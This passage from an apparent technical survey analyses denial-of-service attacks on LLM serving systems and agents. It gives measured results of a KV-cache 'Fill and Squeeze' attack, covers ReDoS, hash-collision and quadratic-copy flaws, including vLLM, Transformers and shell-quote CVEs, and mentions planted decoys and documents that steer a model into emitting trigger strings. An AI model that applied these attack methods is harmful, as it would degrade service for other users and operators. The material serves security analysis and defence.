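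The time needed to recompute an evicted request can grow with the square of its token count. The attacker needs only a few extra tokens to cause the eviction, and can cause another once the server has recovered.

The attacker can't see how full the cache is but can estimate it from the speed of a reply. To write each new token, the GPU reads the stored keys and values of all the running requests. The time per token is therefore roughly

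t = a·F/W + b,

where F is the total number of tokens in the active cache, a the bytes stored per token, W the memory bandwidth, and b the time for other work. If the cache holds 33 GB and the GPU reads 1,000 GB per second, the first term is 33 milliseconds. This also helps explain how the workload in Zhou and colleagues' experiment could slow down although the cache never filled.

Wang and colleagues trained a small statistical model to estimate cache use from these times. In the laboratory, it identified the correct level out of ten 87 percent of the time. The attacker uses the estimate to choose between long and short requests, and pauses when the cache is too full so that the scheduler doesn't evict the attacker's own requests.

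The main experiment used one GPU and simulated ordinary traffic. The table gives other users' average wait for the first token, with the attacker's cost in brackets:

| Model | No attack | *ExtendAttack* alone | Fill and Squeeze, plain requests | Fill and Squeeze, encoded questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 s | 0.85 s ($0.92) | 11.05 s ($0.75) | 35.95 s ($0.42) |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.13 s | 10.55 s ($0.68) | 97.83 s ($0.67) | 104.50 s ($0.46) |
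| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.08 s | 13.29 s ($0.85) | 5.31 s ($0.95) | 16.08 s ($0.86) |

The 75- to 742-fold increase in waiting time reported in the abstract comes from plain requests on Qwen and Gemma. On the DeepSeek model, the increase was 68-fold, and *ExtendAttack* alone did more damage for less money. Controlling the scheduler clearly helped the attack on Qwen and Gemma, but DeepSeek was already easy to slow down by sending long requests at fixed intervals.

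Delays were also very uneven across users. With plain requests on Qwen, the slowest one percent of users waited about 400 seconds or more, which accounts for at least 4 seconds of the 11-second average. Once an answer began, its tokens took more than five times as long as normal to arrive.

Wang and colleagues tested the parts of the attack separately on Qwen. The average wait was 12.1 seconds under the full attack and 3.6 seconds under Fill alone. Squeeze alone had no effect, because its short requests never filled the memory. Fill alone caused 854 evictions, compared with 268 in the full attack, so eviction counts are a poor measure of delay. Much of the harm to waiting users probably comes from the blocked queue.

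### Limits of the server attack

The attack works only if all customers share one memory pool without individual quotas and the scheduler does not let smaller requests pass a blocked one. The attacker also needs to see when each token arrives. If the provider limits each account, the attacker needs several accounts, but a limit that applies to the whole organisation or payment method may still stop the attack.

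Extra capacity also helps protect the server. When Wang and colleagues spread a model over eight GPUs, an attack of the same strength no longer worked, though a stronger, more expensive one might. In simulations based on real traffic records, the attack cost about 40 percent less during busy periods because ordinary users had already filled much of the cache.

Llama 3.1 was hardly affected even on a small server, because it tended to finish early and the test limited its context to 8,192 tokens. Users waited no longer than normal for the first token, although later tokens arrived more slowly.

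SGLang, another serving program, can be easier to overload. It reserves memory for up to 4,096 future tokens per request, so it may refuse new requests while memory is still free. On Gemma, a simpler attack called LoopLLM made users wait 267 seconds, compared with 212 under Fill and Squeeze. On Qwen, however, Fill and Squeeze made them wait 42 seconds, compared with 13 under LoopLLM.

Wang and colleagues worked with an industry partner to observe a production deployment of a much larger Qwen model. They tested only whether they could estimate its memory use, and did not attack it or any other commercial service. Their estimates were 77 percent accurate with one copy of the server and 68 percent accurate when requests alternated between two. At low load, no token arrived more than 200 milliseconds after the previous one. At the highest load, 56 gaps exceeded a second, although gaps of more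 than 200 milliseconds were more common at medium load than at the highest. Other customers' ordinary traffic therefore affected response times, but these observations are not evidence of how well the service would withstand a deliberate attack.

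## Algorithmic-complexity flaws in the software around the model

An agent can also hang in the ordinary programs that run before and after each model call to split text into tokens, look for tool calls and run commands. These programs usually take a tiny fraction of the time the model needs, but some take minutes or hours on particular inputs, even short ones. If an attacker can supply such an input, the program has an algorithmic-complexity flaw.

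*SlowFuzz* (Petsios et al., 2017) defines an algorithmic-complexity flaw as a worst-case running time or memory use far above the average, for inputs that a user controls. For example, a sorting program might typically take about n·log₂ n steps to sort n items, but n² steps if the items arrive in an unfavorable order. For 100,000 items, that means about 1.7 million steps typically and 10 billion in the unfavorable case.

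This definition doesn't cover programs that are slow on every large input. For inputs of a given size, these programs do about as much work in the typical case as in the worst case, but that is far more than their job requires, and an attacker can exploit them by sending a larger input than usual. Security advisories cover both kinds of flaw, so it makes sense to compare the worst case with what the job requires as well as with the average.

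### Colliding keys in a hash table

In *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, Crosby and Wallach (2003) described these attacks as a new class, though they knew of isolated earlier cases. One was a web page with nested tables that took a browser a disproportionate amount of work to lay out.

Their main target was the hash table, which stores values under keys, as a phone book stores phone numbers under names. A hash function turns each key into a number that determines which of the table's buckets the key goes in. If the keys are spread evenly, each bucket holds only a few, so the program can find any key almost immediately.

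Two keys that land in the same bucket are said to collide, and the program links them in a chain. Before it adds another key to that bucket, it compares the new key with each one in the chain to check for duplicates. If all n keys land in one bucket, adding them takes

0 + 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1) = n(n − 1)/2

comparisons, or about 4 billion for 90,000 keys.

In a hash table with b buckets, the probability that n random keys all land in the same bucket is (1/b)^(n−1), so this practically never happens by chance. But an attacker who knows the hash function can choose keys that collide.

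Crosby and Wallach did this for the programming language Perl. Its hash function processed a key one character at a time and kept a running 32-bit value. They searched for eight-letter strings that left this value at zero if it started at zero. Joining such strings in any order also gives zero, so a few of them can produce many colliding keys. In half an hour on a 450 MHz processor, they found 46 strings for one version of Perl. Joined three at a time, these gave 46³ = 97,336 keys of 24 letters.

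They repeated the search for a second version of Perl with a different hash function, then loaded about 90,000 keys from each set into both versions:

| Keys designed for | Time in Perl 5.6.1 | Time in Perl 5.8.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Perl 5.6.1 | 6,506 s | under 2 s |
| Perl 5.8.0 | under 2 s | 6,838 s |

Each set of keys took almost two hours in the version it was designed for and under two seconds in the other, so the delay came from the match between the keys and the hash function, not from the amount of data.

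The attack also worked over a network. Bro, a program that watches network traffic for intruders, took 0.86 minutes to process about 65,000 random packets and 44.5 minutes for the same number of colliding ones. Attack traffic of just 16 kilobits per second, less than a dial-up modem could carry, made Bro miss up to 71 percent of the traffic.

However, a bad worst case isn't always serious. Colliding web addresses slowed Squid, a program that stores copies of web pages, by only about 1.7 milliseconds per request. Quadratic growth is dangerous only if the attacker can make the input large. The Apache web server took quadratic time to join repeated header fields in a request, but it already limited requests to 100 fields, too few for the delay to matter.

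Crosby and Wallach's preferred repair is universal hashing. When the program starts, it picks a hash function at random from a large family in which any two keys have only a small probability of colliding. The attacker doesn't know which function it picked, so they can't prepare colliding keys. Lookups still return the same values, but a program that lists the whole table may get the entries in a different order. In a speed test with data too large for the processor's cache, one of these functions handled 33 MB per second, compared with 50 MB per second for the simplest and least secure alternative.

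Crosby and Wallach contrast their algorithmic-complexity attacks with one on secure web servers, in which a client makes the server perform many RSA decryptions, which inherently take a lot of computation. Other researchers had suggested making each client solve a puzzle first, so that an attacker would have to do some work too. Crosby and Wallach consider this reasonable for RSA, but out of place when an operation is slow only because the programmer chose a poor algorithm.

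### How a regular expression can take exponential time

A regular expression is a pattern that describes a set of strings. Programs use regular expressions to check and extract text, and the software that does the matching is called the engine. Some expressions take an extremely long time to process certain strings, and denial of service that exploits this is called ReDoS.

A standard example is the expression (a+)+$. The plus sign means "one or more" and the dollar sign marks the end of the text, so the expression matches one or more groups, each containing one or more a's, that reach the end of the text.

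Many engines work by backtracking, which means that when one way of matching the text fails, they return to the last point where they had a choice and try another. Suppose the text is three a's followed by a b. The engine first takes all three a's as one group and checks whether the text ends there. It doesn't, because of the b. The engine then tries splitting the a's into groups of two and one, then one and two, then one, one and one, and each attempt fails at the same b.

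A run of n letters has n − 1 gaps. Each gap either separates two groups or doesn't, so there are 2^(n−1) ways to split all n letters. For n = 30, that is 536,870,912 splits from the first position alone. Attempts that stop before the last a bring the total to 2^n − 1, about twice as many. At 100 million splits per second, 30 letters would take about 5 seconds and 40 letters about an hour and a half.

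Without the final b, the first attempt would succeed and the engine would stop, so a developer who tests the expression only on text that matches may never notice the problem.

This expression is simple to repair by removing the outer repetition, because (a+)$ matches exactly the same text. From the first position, the engine matches all n letters, fails at $, and backtracks one letter at a time, so it makes n attempts instead of 2^(n−1).

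But a program that searches for a match anywhere in the text starts again from the second letter, then from the third, and so on. For a string of n letters, this takes n + (n − 1) + … + 1 = n(n + 1)/2 attempts, or 465 for 30 letters. The repaired expression is fast on short strings, but its running time still grows quadratically, so a very long string can slow it down.

Another solution is to change the engine. *SoK* (Bhuiyan, Çakar and colleagues, 2024), a review of ReDoS research, traces most work in the field to two engine designs. One is the backtracking design, from a 1994 library by Spencer. The other, published by Thompson in 1968, tracks all the partial matches that are still possible and updates them together as it reads each character. It treats different splits that lead to the same point in the expression as one, so for a given expression the time grows only linearly with the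 length of the text. But this design can't easily support some popular features, such as requiring one part of the text to repeat an earlier part.

A backtracking engine can also record which combinations of text position and point in the expression have already failed, and skip them if they come up again. This technique, called memoisation, changes how much work the engine does but not whether the text matches.

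Several languages have adopted such defences. Bhuiyan and colleagues found that the standard engines of Go and Rust guarantee that matching takes time linear in the length of the text. Ruby has used memoisation by default since 2022, except for expressions with the more advanced features. C# and Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, offer a safer engine that developers have to turn on. Python's standard engine had no defence, which matters for agents because much of the software around language models is written in Python.

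### Copying a list to add one item

The other textbook flaw needs no special input. Suppose a program splits a text into n words and collects them in a list. To add each word, it copies the old list into a new one and puts the word at the end. Adding word number k therefore requires copying k − 1 earlier words. The total is n(n − 1)/2 copies, the same as the number of comparisons in the overloaded hash table.

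For 100 words, that comes to 4,950 copies, which no user would notice. For 100,000 words, it is 4,999,950,000, or about 5 billion.

To repair the flaw, the program can keep one list and add each new word to the end. When the list outgrows its memory, the program copies it to a space twice as large. For n words, these moves copy fewer than 2n words in total, so 100,000 words take at most about 300,000 steps. The program still produces the same words in the same order.

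The input cost of a long agent task contains the same formula, but the agent needs the text it rereads, while the program doesn't need its old copies of the list.

### When a slow expression is a vulnerability

Researchers and developers disagree about how much ReDoS matters. Bhuiyan and colleagues reviewed 35 papers and found no common definition of a vulnerable regular expression. Some papers count the steps an engine takes, with thresholds from 10,000 to 10 billion. Others measure time, with thresholds from 1 to 100 seconds. Bhuiyan and colleagues found no clear reason for the step thresholds, and point out that heavy processor use doesn't always indicate a vulnerability.

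The choice of threshold matters little for an exponential expression. If each split counts as a step, (a+)+$ exceeds the lowest threshold at 15 letters and the highest at 35. The choice matters much more for the repaired version, which is quadratic and exceeds the lowest threshold at 141 letters but the highest only at about 141,000. The dispute over thresholds is therefore mostly about quadratic and similar cases.

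A slow expression can be attacked only if the program uses an engine that is slow on it and the attacker can get a suitable string to it. Most of the papers test expressions in isolation, and only seven of the 35 consider whether an attacker could reach the expression in a complete application. For instance, an expression that reads a server's own configuration file may be very slow in theory but harmless, because outsiders can't change the file.

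Many tests also rely on very long inputs. Bhuiyan and colleagues cite a paper in which a 10-second delay required between 100,000 and a million characters, although popular web servers limit request headers to about 8,000. Few of the papers report attacks on a running system, and only one measures how much an attack slowed the service for other users.

Developers have grown impatient with the resulting reports. GitHub engineers describe ReDoS as a low-severity problem that is easy to create by accident, and one critic calls the reports "malicious noise". Maintainers have formally disputed several CVE entries. Slow regular expressions caused outages at Stack Overflow in 2016 and Cloudflare in 2019, but both were accidents. Bhuiyan and colleagues knew of no public account of a real attack that used ReDoS.

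The researchers still argue that most performance bugs could become denial-of-service attacks if someone exploited them. In earlier experiments, two of the researchers found that an attacker with modest resources could do damage with delays of less than a second, so some of the time thresholds may be too high.

The objection about long inputs is weaker for agents than for traditional web applications. A header limit doesn't protect an agent that fetches whole web pages and research papers, since a single page may contain 100,000 characters. If the agent passes that text to a quadratic-time parser, the attacker may not need to send a request at all. Whether an attacker can reach the flawed code matters just as much for agents as for web applications.

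Language models can also introduce these flaws. Bhuiyan and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-3.5 often wrote expressions with polynomial worst cases. That model is several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about today's coding agents.

### Searching for worst cases

Developers can't easily find these flaws by reading code, because small implementation details can change a program's worst-case performance. Petsios and colleagues therefore built SlowFuzz, which searches for inputs that make a program run slowly, without using any information about the program's purpose.

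SlowFuzz is a fuzzer, like AgentDoS, but it changes bytes instead of rewriting requests to an agent. It starts with one or more sample inputs, alters one at random, and runs the program on the result. If the program executes more instructions than before, SlowFuzz keeps the altered input for further changes. It counts instructions instead of measuring running time, which also depends on what else the computer is doing. SlowFuzz can also learn which kinds of change, and which positions in the input, have been most successful.

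Petsios and colleagues illustrate the method with a simple version of quicksort, a common sorting algorithm. It picks the first number in the list, splits the rest into smaller and larger numbers, then repeats this on each part. If the list is already in order, the first number is always the smallest, so each split removes only that number and the work becomes quadratic. Sorting the list 8, 5, 3, 7, 9 executes 37 lines of code. When SlowFuzz changes the 8 to a 1, the count rises to 52, so it keeps the change. Further changes lead to a fully sorted list, even though SlowFuzz has no information about how quicksort works.

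Ordinary fuzzers mostly look for inputs that reach new parts of the code. They are less suited to finding algorithmic-complexity flaws because a slow input may just repeat the same loop many more times.

SlowFuzz found large slowdowns in some real programs and small ones in others. In sorting routines from four operating systems and libraries, its 64-byte inputs increased the number of instructions by between 9 percent and a factor of 3.3. The decompression program bzip2 took up to 0.21 seconds instead of 0.0006 to process files of no more than 250 bytes, a slowdown of about 300 times. Part of the delay came from an obsolete feature that bzip2 still supported for old files. Each delay is short, but an attacker could send many such files.

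In another test, SlowFuzz generated its own regular expressions of up to 10 characters. In 100 sessions, it produced 6,201 valid expressions that slowed PCRE, a widely used regular-expression engine. A separate analysis tool classified 765 of them as worse than quadratic and 78 as exponential. One of these, (b+)+c, has the same nested repetition as the textbook example.

This test matters mainly for services that let users supply their own expressions. More often, the developer writes the expression and the attacker controls only the text. When Petsios and colleagues tested 25 expressions from web firewalls this way, SlowFuzz increased the number of instructions by only 8 to 25 percent. The expressions may not have had a bad worst case, or SlowFuzz may have failed to find it.

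The search can also be slow. After about 40 hours on one processor, SlowFuzz had found 20 collisions among 64 keys in a PHP hash table. Crosby and Wallach found tens of thousands of colliding keys for Perl in under an hour because they studied the hash function first.

SlowFuzz also doesn't determine how fast the running time grows with input size. A developer can estimate this by timing the program on similar inputs of increasing size.

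### A tool-call parser in vLLM

The serving program vLLM has had both textbook flaws. One was in the parser that detects Python-style tool calls. It used a regular expression with several levels of nested repetition, according to OSV's *GHSA-w6q7-j642-7c25* (2025), also listed as CVE-2025-48887.

The expression had to recognise a list of tool calls, each with its own list of arguments. But it allowed almost any text as the value of an argument, including text that looked like further arguments or calls. The engine could therefore divide the same string in many different ways, and if the string turned out not to be a valid list, it tried them all. The advisory gives these times for matching crafted strings:

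| Length of string | Time |
|---|---|
| 38 characters | 0.001 s |
| 54 characters | 0.025 s |
| 70 characters | 0.52 s |
| 86 characters | 13.3 s |
| 102 characters | 319 s |

The time grows exponentially, by a factor of about 20 to 26 for every 16 additional characters. If the pattern continued, a 118-character string would take about two hours.

The times come from a script that ran the expression by itself, so they don't show how easily an outsider could attack a server. A tool-call parser normally reads the model's output, so the attacker would probably have to get the model to reproduce the crafted string, perhaps by asking for it directly or planting the request in a document. Limiting the length of the reply would not prevent this, because a string of 102 ordinary characters takes up at most about 102 tokens, which would fit within even a very strict output cap.

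The flaw can also look like an attack on the model server. According to OSV, vLLM may not promptly release a request's KV cache while the parser is working, so stuck requests can fill the GPU's memory and slow down other users' requests. An operator who sees a full cache might suspect long prompts or answers, although the cause is a short string in an ordinary parser.

The flaw affected versions from 0.6.4 until the developers changed the expression in version 0.9.0. The advisory describes the new growth rate as quadratic and warns that the expression may still be a problem. Like the repair of the textbook example, the change eliminates extreme processing times for short strings but leaves some risk from long ones.

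### Image and audio placeholders in vLLM

vLLM's other flaw involved list copying. GCVE's *GHSA-VC6M-HM49-G9QG* (2025), also known as CVE-2025-46560, concerns the code that prepared input for Phi-4 Multimodal, a model that accepts images and sound as well as text. The user's prompt contains a short placeholder for each image or recording, and the code replaces it with as many tokens as the model needs for that item. For every replacement, it built a new list by copying all the tokens before and after the placeholder.

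An attacker could exploit this with a prompt containing very many placeholders. In the advisory's measurements, an input of size 100 took 0.002 seconds, one of 3,200 took 2.7 seconds, and one of 6,400 took 11.9 seconds. Each doubling of the input size multiplied the time by 3.5 to 4.9, so the growth is approximately quadratic. The advisory calls it "exponential" at one point, which is inconsistent with these measurements.

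The advisory estimates that 10,000 placeholders would require about 100 million operations. This estimate seems to leave out the growth of the list as the placeholders expand. If each placeholder became 100 tokens, the final list would contain a million tokens, and the code would copy tokens about 5 billion times while building it.

The recommended repair is to go through the prompt once and write the result into a new list, which gives the same tokens for a cost proportional to the length of the result. The flaw was present from version 0.8.0 and fixed in 0.8.5. (GCVE files it under CWE-1333, the catalogue entry for inefficient regular expressions, although the faulty code copied lists.)

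This flaw was probably easier to exploit than the one in the tool-call parser. The code processed the user's prompt before it reached the model, so the attacker didn't have to make the model do anything.

### Cleaning up text in Transformers

Software can also fail while cleaning up the model's output. Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library includes a tokeniser for Nougat, a model that converts pages of scientific papers into text. GitLab's *CVE-2024-12720* (2025) reports that a regular expression in this tokeniser took exponential time on crafted input. According to the security company SentinelOne, the affected routine removes formatting errors from the model's output before returning it, and Transformers 4.46.3 and earlier versions are vulnerable.

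SentinelOne says the danger arises when applications pass untrusted text through the tokeniser. But in normal use the text comes from the model, so an attacker would have to create a document that makes Nougat write a string that triggers the flaw. That is harder than sending the string directly, and neither source measures how often it would work. An agent that reads papers from the web would give an attacker a chance to try.

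### Splitting commands with shell-quote

The most recent example is in shell-quote, a JavaScript library that a tool might use if it has to inspect or run commands. The library splits a command line into separate words. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-13311* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in every version before 1.8.5. After finding the words, the library added them to its result list one at a time and copied the whole list each time.

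The attacker doesn't need unusual characters, because any long enough series of words separated by spaces has the same effect. The amount of computation grows quadratically with the number of words.

The flaw is worse in Node.js than it might be elsewhere, because Node.js normally handles all requests in a single thread. While it is splitting one long string, it can't answer other requests. TuxCare, a company that supplies security updates, reports a test in which one request of about 63 KB froze a simple server for around 4.5 seconds. During the freeze, 27 consecutive small requests from a second program had to wait, the longest for 4.4 seconds. The server normally answered these requests in about a millisecond.

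The test request contained about 32,000 words, which would require about 512 million copies. A request ten times as long would require a hundred times as many copies and, at the same speed, would block the server for seven or eight minutes. This is consistent with what TuxCare states, that a few hundred kilobytes could extend the outage to minutes.

The severity ratings don't reliably show how fast processing time grows with input size. INCIBE rates the shell-quote flaw as high, while both vLLM flaws are rated medium, even though one of them made a 102-character input take more than five minutes to process. The ratings use different versions of the scoring system, and those for vLLM assume the attacker already has some access to the service.

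These records don't list any agent affected by the shell-quote flaw. An agent would be vulnerable if it used an old version of the library and passed it a long command that an attacker had influenced. Similar flaws in other common libraries could also affect agents. TuxCare mentions quadratic parsers reported in 2026 in markdown-it (formatted text), js-yaml (configuration files) and python-multipart (web uploads). An agent that reads files from strangers may use several such libraries before any text reaches the model.

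## Telling a designed function from a flaw

The developers of shell-quote could stop copying the list and still return the same words, but an agent has to reread its conversation to choose the next action. This difference suggests a test of whether an attacker has exploited a flaw or merely made a working system do a lot of work.

### The test and its premises

The test compares a component with other ways of doing the same job:

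1. A component's job consists of the inputs it must accept and the acceptable outputs for each.
2. The attacker chooses the input, so the relevant cost is the worst case among inputs that the attacker can supply.
3. If another implementation could produce the same outputs for every permitted input at a far lower worst-case cost, the excess comes from the implementation, and the component has a flaw.
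4. If nobody knows of such an implementation, the cost is what the requested work takes, and the attacker is using a designed function against finite capacity.

The comparison can be written as an excess factor,

W(n)/W*(n),

where W(n) is the component's worst-case cost for inputs of size n and W*(n) is the lowest worst-case cost of any known implementation with the same outputs. Crosby and Wallach give the example of a binary tree, which stores items so that a search can go left or right at each one. If the items arrive already sorted, a simple binary tree turns into one long chain, and adding 100,000 items takes about 5 billion comparisons. A balanced tree, which rearranges itself as it grows, needs about 1.7 million. Both trees store the same items, so the simple one has an excess factor of about 3,000.

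The amplification factor compares two inputs to one system, while the excess factor compares two systems on the same worst-case inputs. The 100-step laptop task used 57 times as many input tokens as the normal one, but another harness running the same 100 steps with the same prompts would use just as many.

Requiring identical outputs excludes replacements that are faster only because they drop a feature, and the words "every permitted input" exclude those that reject the hard cases. How much less of a resource the replacement must use is a matter of judgement. For example, the Codex bug that caused cache misses could in principle have raised the input cost of a 100-step task up to eightfold without changing the result. That is a performance bug, but it would be a vulnerability only if an outsider could trigger it.

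Input size also matters. Apache's quadratic method of joining header fields was wasteful, but its limit of 100 fields kept the waste too small to notice. Crosby and Wallach call some programs "lucky" because their inputs happen to limit what an attacker can choose, and warn that this can change. Longer internet addresses, for instance, give an attacker more possible keys.

This wording of the test combines several sources, none of which states it in full. The closest early version is Crosby and Wallach's contrast between RSA decryption, which inherently requires a lot of computation, and the layout of nested web tables, which was slow only because of a poor algorithm.

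### Floods and vulnerabilities

Network researchers had long made a similar distinction. Handley and Rescorla separate attacks that exploit poor software quality from those that exhaust the resources an application uses for its intended task. Their example of poor quality is the "ping of death", which became widely known in 1996. A single network message whose fragments added up to more than the permitted 65,535 bytes crashed many popular operating systems. They consider this a significant problem but not an architectural one, because a patch fixes it.

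Enough valid requests can overwhelm any target that services them, so no patch can end flooding attacks. CAPEC, a catalogue of attack patterns from the research organisation MITRE, lists only one prerequisite for flooding, which is that the target services requests.

The Information Sciences Institute's *DDoS attack categorization* gives two clues for telling a flood from an attack on a vulnerability. A flood normally does harm only while it lasts, although some systems crash or never release the memory it used up. An attack on a vulnerability may need only one or a few packets, for example when a malformed input sends a program into an infinite loop.

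Conventional network software usually does little work for each packet, so a large effect from a single packet suggests a defect. That inference is unreliable for agents, because the amount of work an agent does for a message depends on what its model generates. A planted page can lead to a hundred model calls, and one prompt can occupy a small server for four minutes, without any bug in the software.

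Mirkovic and Reiher's *A Taxonomy of DDoS Attack and DDoS Defense Mechanisms* (2004) distinguishes semantic attacks, which exploit a particular feature or bug to consume excess resources, from brute-force attacks, which send a vast number of seemingly legitimate requests. The semantic category therefore includes attacks on designed functions as well as flaws. In the SYN attack, which the paper classifies as semantic, a client opens many connections and never completes them, and the server reserves space for each one, as the protocol requires.

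Mirkovic and Reiher distinguish semantic from brute-force attacks largely by what the victim can do. Changing the protocol or filtering traffic usually reduces the harm from a semantic attack, but a filter against brute force also blocks genuine users. They acknowledge that the line between the categories is thin. The term "flood" has also broadened. *Application layer denial of service attacks* (Mantas, Stakhanova and colleagues, 2015) notes that a 2013 classification put attacks that read or send data very slowly under flooding, even though they don't need a high volume of traffic.

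One attack can involve both causes. In an Ack-flood, as Handley and Rescorla describe it, the attacker sends packets that claim to belong to connections that don't exist. The server has to look for each connection, and some systems searched inefficiently. A better search reduces the work per packet, but enough packets will still overwhelm the server. Analysts should therefore apply the test to each component rather than to the attack as a whole.

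### Why fast growth does not prove a flaw

*ShadowProbe* (2026), a paper on automatic detection, uses a simpler criterion. It defines an algorithmic-complexity vulnerability as running time that grows faster than linearly with input size for some family of inputs. A tool can check this by timing a program on larger and larger inputs, without knowing what the program is for.

The criterion works well when the extra work is hidden in a library. The paper's example is expandvars, which replaces variable names in a file path with their values. After each replacement, it joins the parts of the path into a new string. This copying is easy to miss because it happens inside ordinary string operations, but it makes the total work grow quadratically with the number of variables. A single pass that writes to a new string could produce the same path, so expandvars counts as a flaw under both the growth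 criterion and the comparison with other implementations.

They disagree when the work a job requires grows quickly with its input. Suppose a user asks for a similarity score for every pair of documents in a set. With 100 documents there are 4,950 scores, and with 200 there are 19,900. Doubling the input roughly quadruples the work, and no implementation can avoid this because it has to write every score. Even the work of sorting by comparisons grows slightly faster than linearly, and no comparison sort can avoid that.

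A program can also be flawed when its resource use grows slowly. One of the agents in the AgentDoS study fetched every address on a list, including repeats. The number of downloads grew only linearly with the length of the list, but a list with 1,000 copies of the same address caused 1,000 downloads, where one would normally be enough. Agents that never delete downloaded files have a similar problem with disk space.

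### Is a missing limit a flaw?

One objection is that a well-designed system would not let anyone request unlimited work. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of software weaknesses, treats a missing limit as a design omission. Developers also issue security advisories for mechanisms that work as specified. One example is an April 2024 GitHub advisory, reproduced in a CWE listing, about QUIC, a protocol for internet connections. QUIC lets one side replace a connection's identifiers, and the other side must confirm each replacement. An attacker can request many replacements while preventing most of the confirmations from being sent, which can exhaust the other side's memory.

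The objection is correct that a missing limit can be a defect, and the test allows for this. "Designed function" describes where the resource use comes from, not whether the design was wise. The distinction is still useful because a better algorithm does the same work with fewer resources, while a limit refuses some work that a legitimate user may want. For example, a cap of 10,000 output tokens would cut off many correct solutions to AIME problems.

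Limits can also hide flaws. Crosby and Wallach describe a DNS cache that stops after checking 100 entries in one chain and treats the address as not stored. This keeps each lookup short, but an attacker can still predict which entries will collide. Limits don't always prevent an attack, either. Crosby and Wallach report that another researcher found a way to overload a four-processor Linux server with 400 packets a second, even though the table he attacked had a size limit.

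### Can a model's reasoning be a flaw?

A developer can check whether two parsers give the same output because parsers have a specification, but a language model has no exact specification. When the retrieved text contained an *OverThink* decoy, o1 reasoned for far longer than the user's question required. If the job is just to answer the question correctly, o1 could clearly do it with much less computation.

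But the test requires a way to handle every permitted input with less computation. A model that always stopped early would fail on many harder questions, and nobody can reliably tell in advance how much reasoning a question needs. The improved accuracy in Si and colleagues' experiment also suggests that some extra reasoning is useful.

On the other hand, susceptibility to decoys isn't inevitable. A decoy that worked well on o3-mini had little effect on o3. If a developer retrained o3-mini to ignore decoys without making it worse at anything else, the old behaviour would look like a training defect. It would not be an algorithmic-complexity flaw, because each token would take as much computation as before retraining, and there would be no inefficient code to replace.

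For models, then, the test has to require equal accuracy on a stated set of tasks instead of identical outputs. The conclusion is statistical and depends on the choice of tasks, so it is weaker than a conclusion about a parser.

### What if no fast method exists?

Some features of regular expressions have no known fast implementation. A backreference, for example, requires one part of the text to repeat an earlier part, which is useful for finding a word typed twice in a row. Matching expressions with backreferences is NP-complete in general, so a polynomial-time method for it would also yield one for many other problems that have no known polynomial-time method.

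Bhuiyan and colleagues found that the engines in Go and Rust leave out features such as backreferences. JavaScript's safer engine hands expressions that use these features to the older backtracking engine, and Ruby offers a time limit for them instead of memoisation. An engine that accepts backreferences and sometimes takes exponential time may pass the test, because nobody knows how to support them efficiently in every case.

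The application that uses the engine may still fail. If its job is to find doubled words, a short program can do that in a single pass by comparing each word with the one before it. The application doesn't need a general method for backreferences, so a slow expression would be avoidable. The job is best described by the outputs the rest of the system needs, not by the method the developer used.

### Verdicts that change over time

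An implementation can become flawed without any change to its code when someone finds a better algorithm. In the case of the SYN attack, a technique called SYN cookies let servers store nothing for a connection until the client completed it, so much of the memory that older servers used for incomplete connections became avoidable. Mirkovic and Reiher note that a server with SYN cookies is still vulnerable to more requests than its network can carry. Against such a server, the same kind of attack is brute force, so they recommend considering the victim's configuration when classifying an attack.

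Regular expressions have changed in the same way. Bhuiyan and colleagues write that an expression that is dangerous in Node.js 15 is safe in Node.js 20. This is presumably true only if the operator has turned on the safer engine. That engine took 1,558 lines of code, about a tenth of the size of the old one. Ruby's defences took 1,100 lines, about 5 percent.

The test depends on the methods known at the time, so each result should include a date and a software version. It is a poor guide to blame, because a developer can't be expected to use an algorithm that nobody has invented. The test still isn't arbitrary, since developers can check at any given time whether a better method is available. Some results will also never change. For example, a program that has to output a million characters will always need to write all of them.

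### Attention, repetition and endless programs

Quadratic attention is a designed function because no known method computes the same outputs as standard attention for every text with far fewer operations. Faster approximations exist, but they generally change the model's outputs.

A server without a KV cache would fail the test, however. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens after a prompt of 100,000. With a cache, the server computes keys and values for about 101,000 tokens. Without one, it recomputes them for the whole sequence each time it generates a token, which adds up to about 100.5 million token computations. The reply would be the same, so the excess factor for this part of the work is nearly 1,000.

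A model that repeats itself up to the output limit may produce useless text, but this is not an algorithmic-complexity flaw in the server. The server does no more work per token than usual, and another server running the same model would need about as much computation to write the same text. The failure to stop is a defect in the model's behaviour unless the user or an instruction on a planted page called for the repetition, in which case the model is carrying out a request.

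An agent with command-line access may write and run a program that never ends. The command-line tool is performing its designed function when it runs this program, though it may lack a sensible time limit. A more efficient tool could not make the program finish, and no tool can always detect such programs in advance, because no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop.

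The program the agent writes has to be judged separately. If the user asked for a list of duplicate files and the agent wrote a loop that never exits, the program has an ordinary bug. If the program finishes but takes hours because it copies the whole list after each file, it has an algorithmic-complexity flaw. If an attacker asked for a program that never ends, running forever is its intended function.

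### Small files that unpack to huge ones

A zip bomb is a small compressed file that expands enormously when a program unpacks it. Bhuiyan and colleagues mention zip bombs as an example of an algorithmic-complexity vulnerability, but by the test, the unpacking itself looks more like a designed function than a flaw. If a 1 MB file represents 1 GB of data, any program that has to deliver all the data must write 1 GB. That amount of work is normal for the size of the output, even though it looks excessive for the size of the input.

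Unpacking a whole file into memory can be a flaw if the agent needs less than the whole file. Suppose it only has to count the lines in a compressed log. A program that unpacks the entire log into memory uses 1 GB, while one that reads it piece by piece needs only a small, fixed amount. The excess memory use is then a flaw in the program, although the second program still takes time to read the whole log.

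A decoder for the DAG-CBOR data format had a clearer flaw, according to an advisory in a Common Weakness Enumeration listing. In this format, the number of entries in a list comes before the entries. The decoder immediately reserved memory for that many entries, even if they never arrived. It had a memory limit, but counted usage only as it decoded each entry, so the limit didn't cover the reserved memory. Nesting lists made the problem worse.

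A decoder that allocates memory as entries arrive would return the same data for valid files and use far less memory on files that declare more entries than they contain. This decoder reserved space for data that might not exist, whereas a zip bomb contains the data that fills the memory.

### Output grammars supplied by users

Some model services let customers supply a grammar, a formal description of the replies they will accept. Before the model starts writing, the server compiles the grammar into a structure for ruling out unsuitable tokens. A customer might supply a short grammar that takes a very long time to compile.

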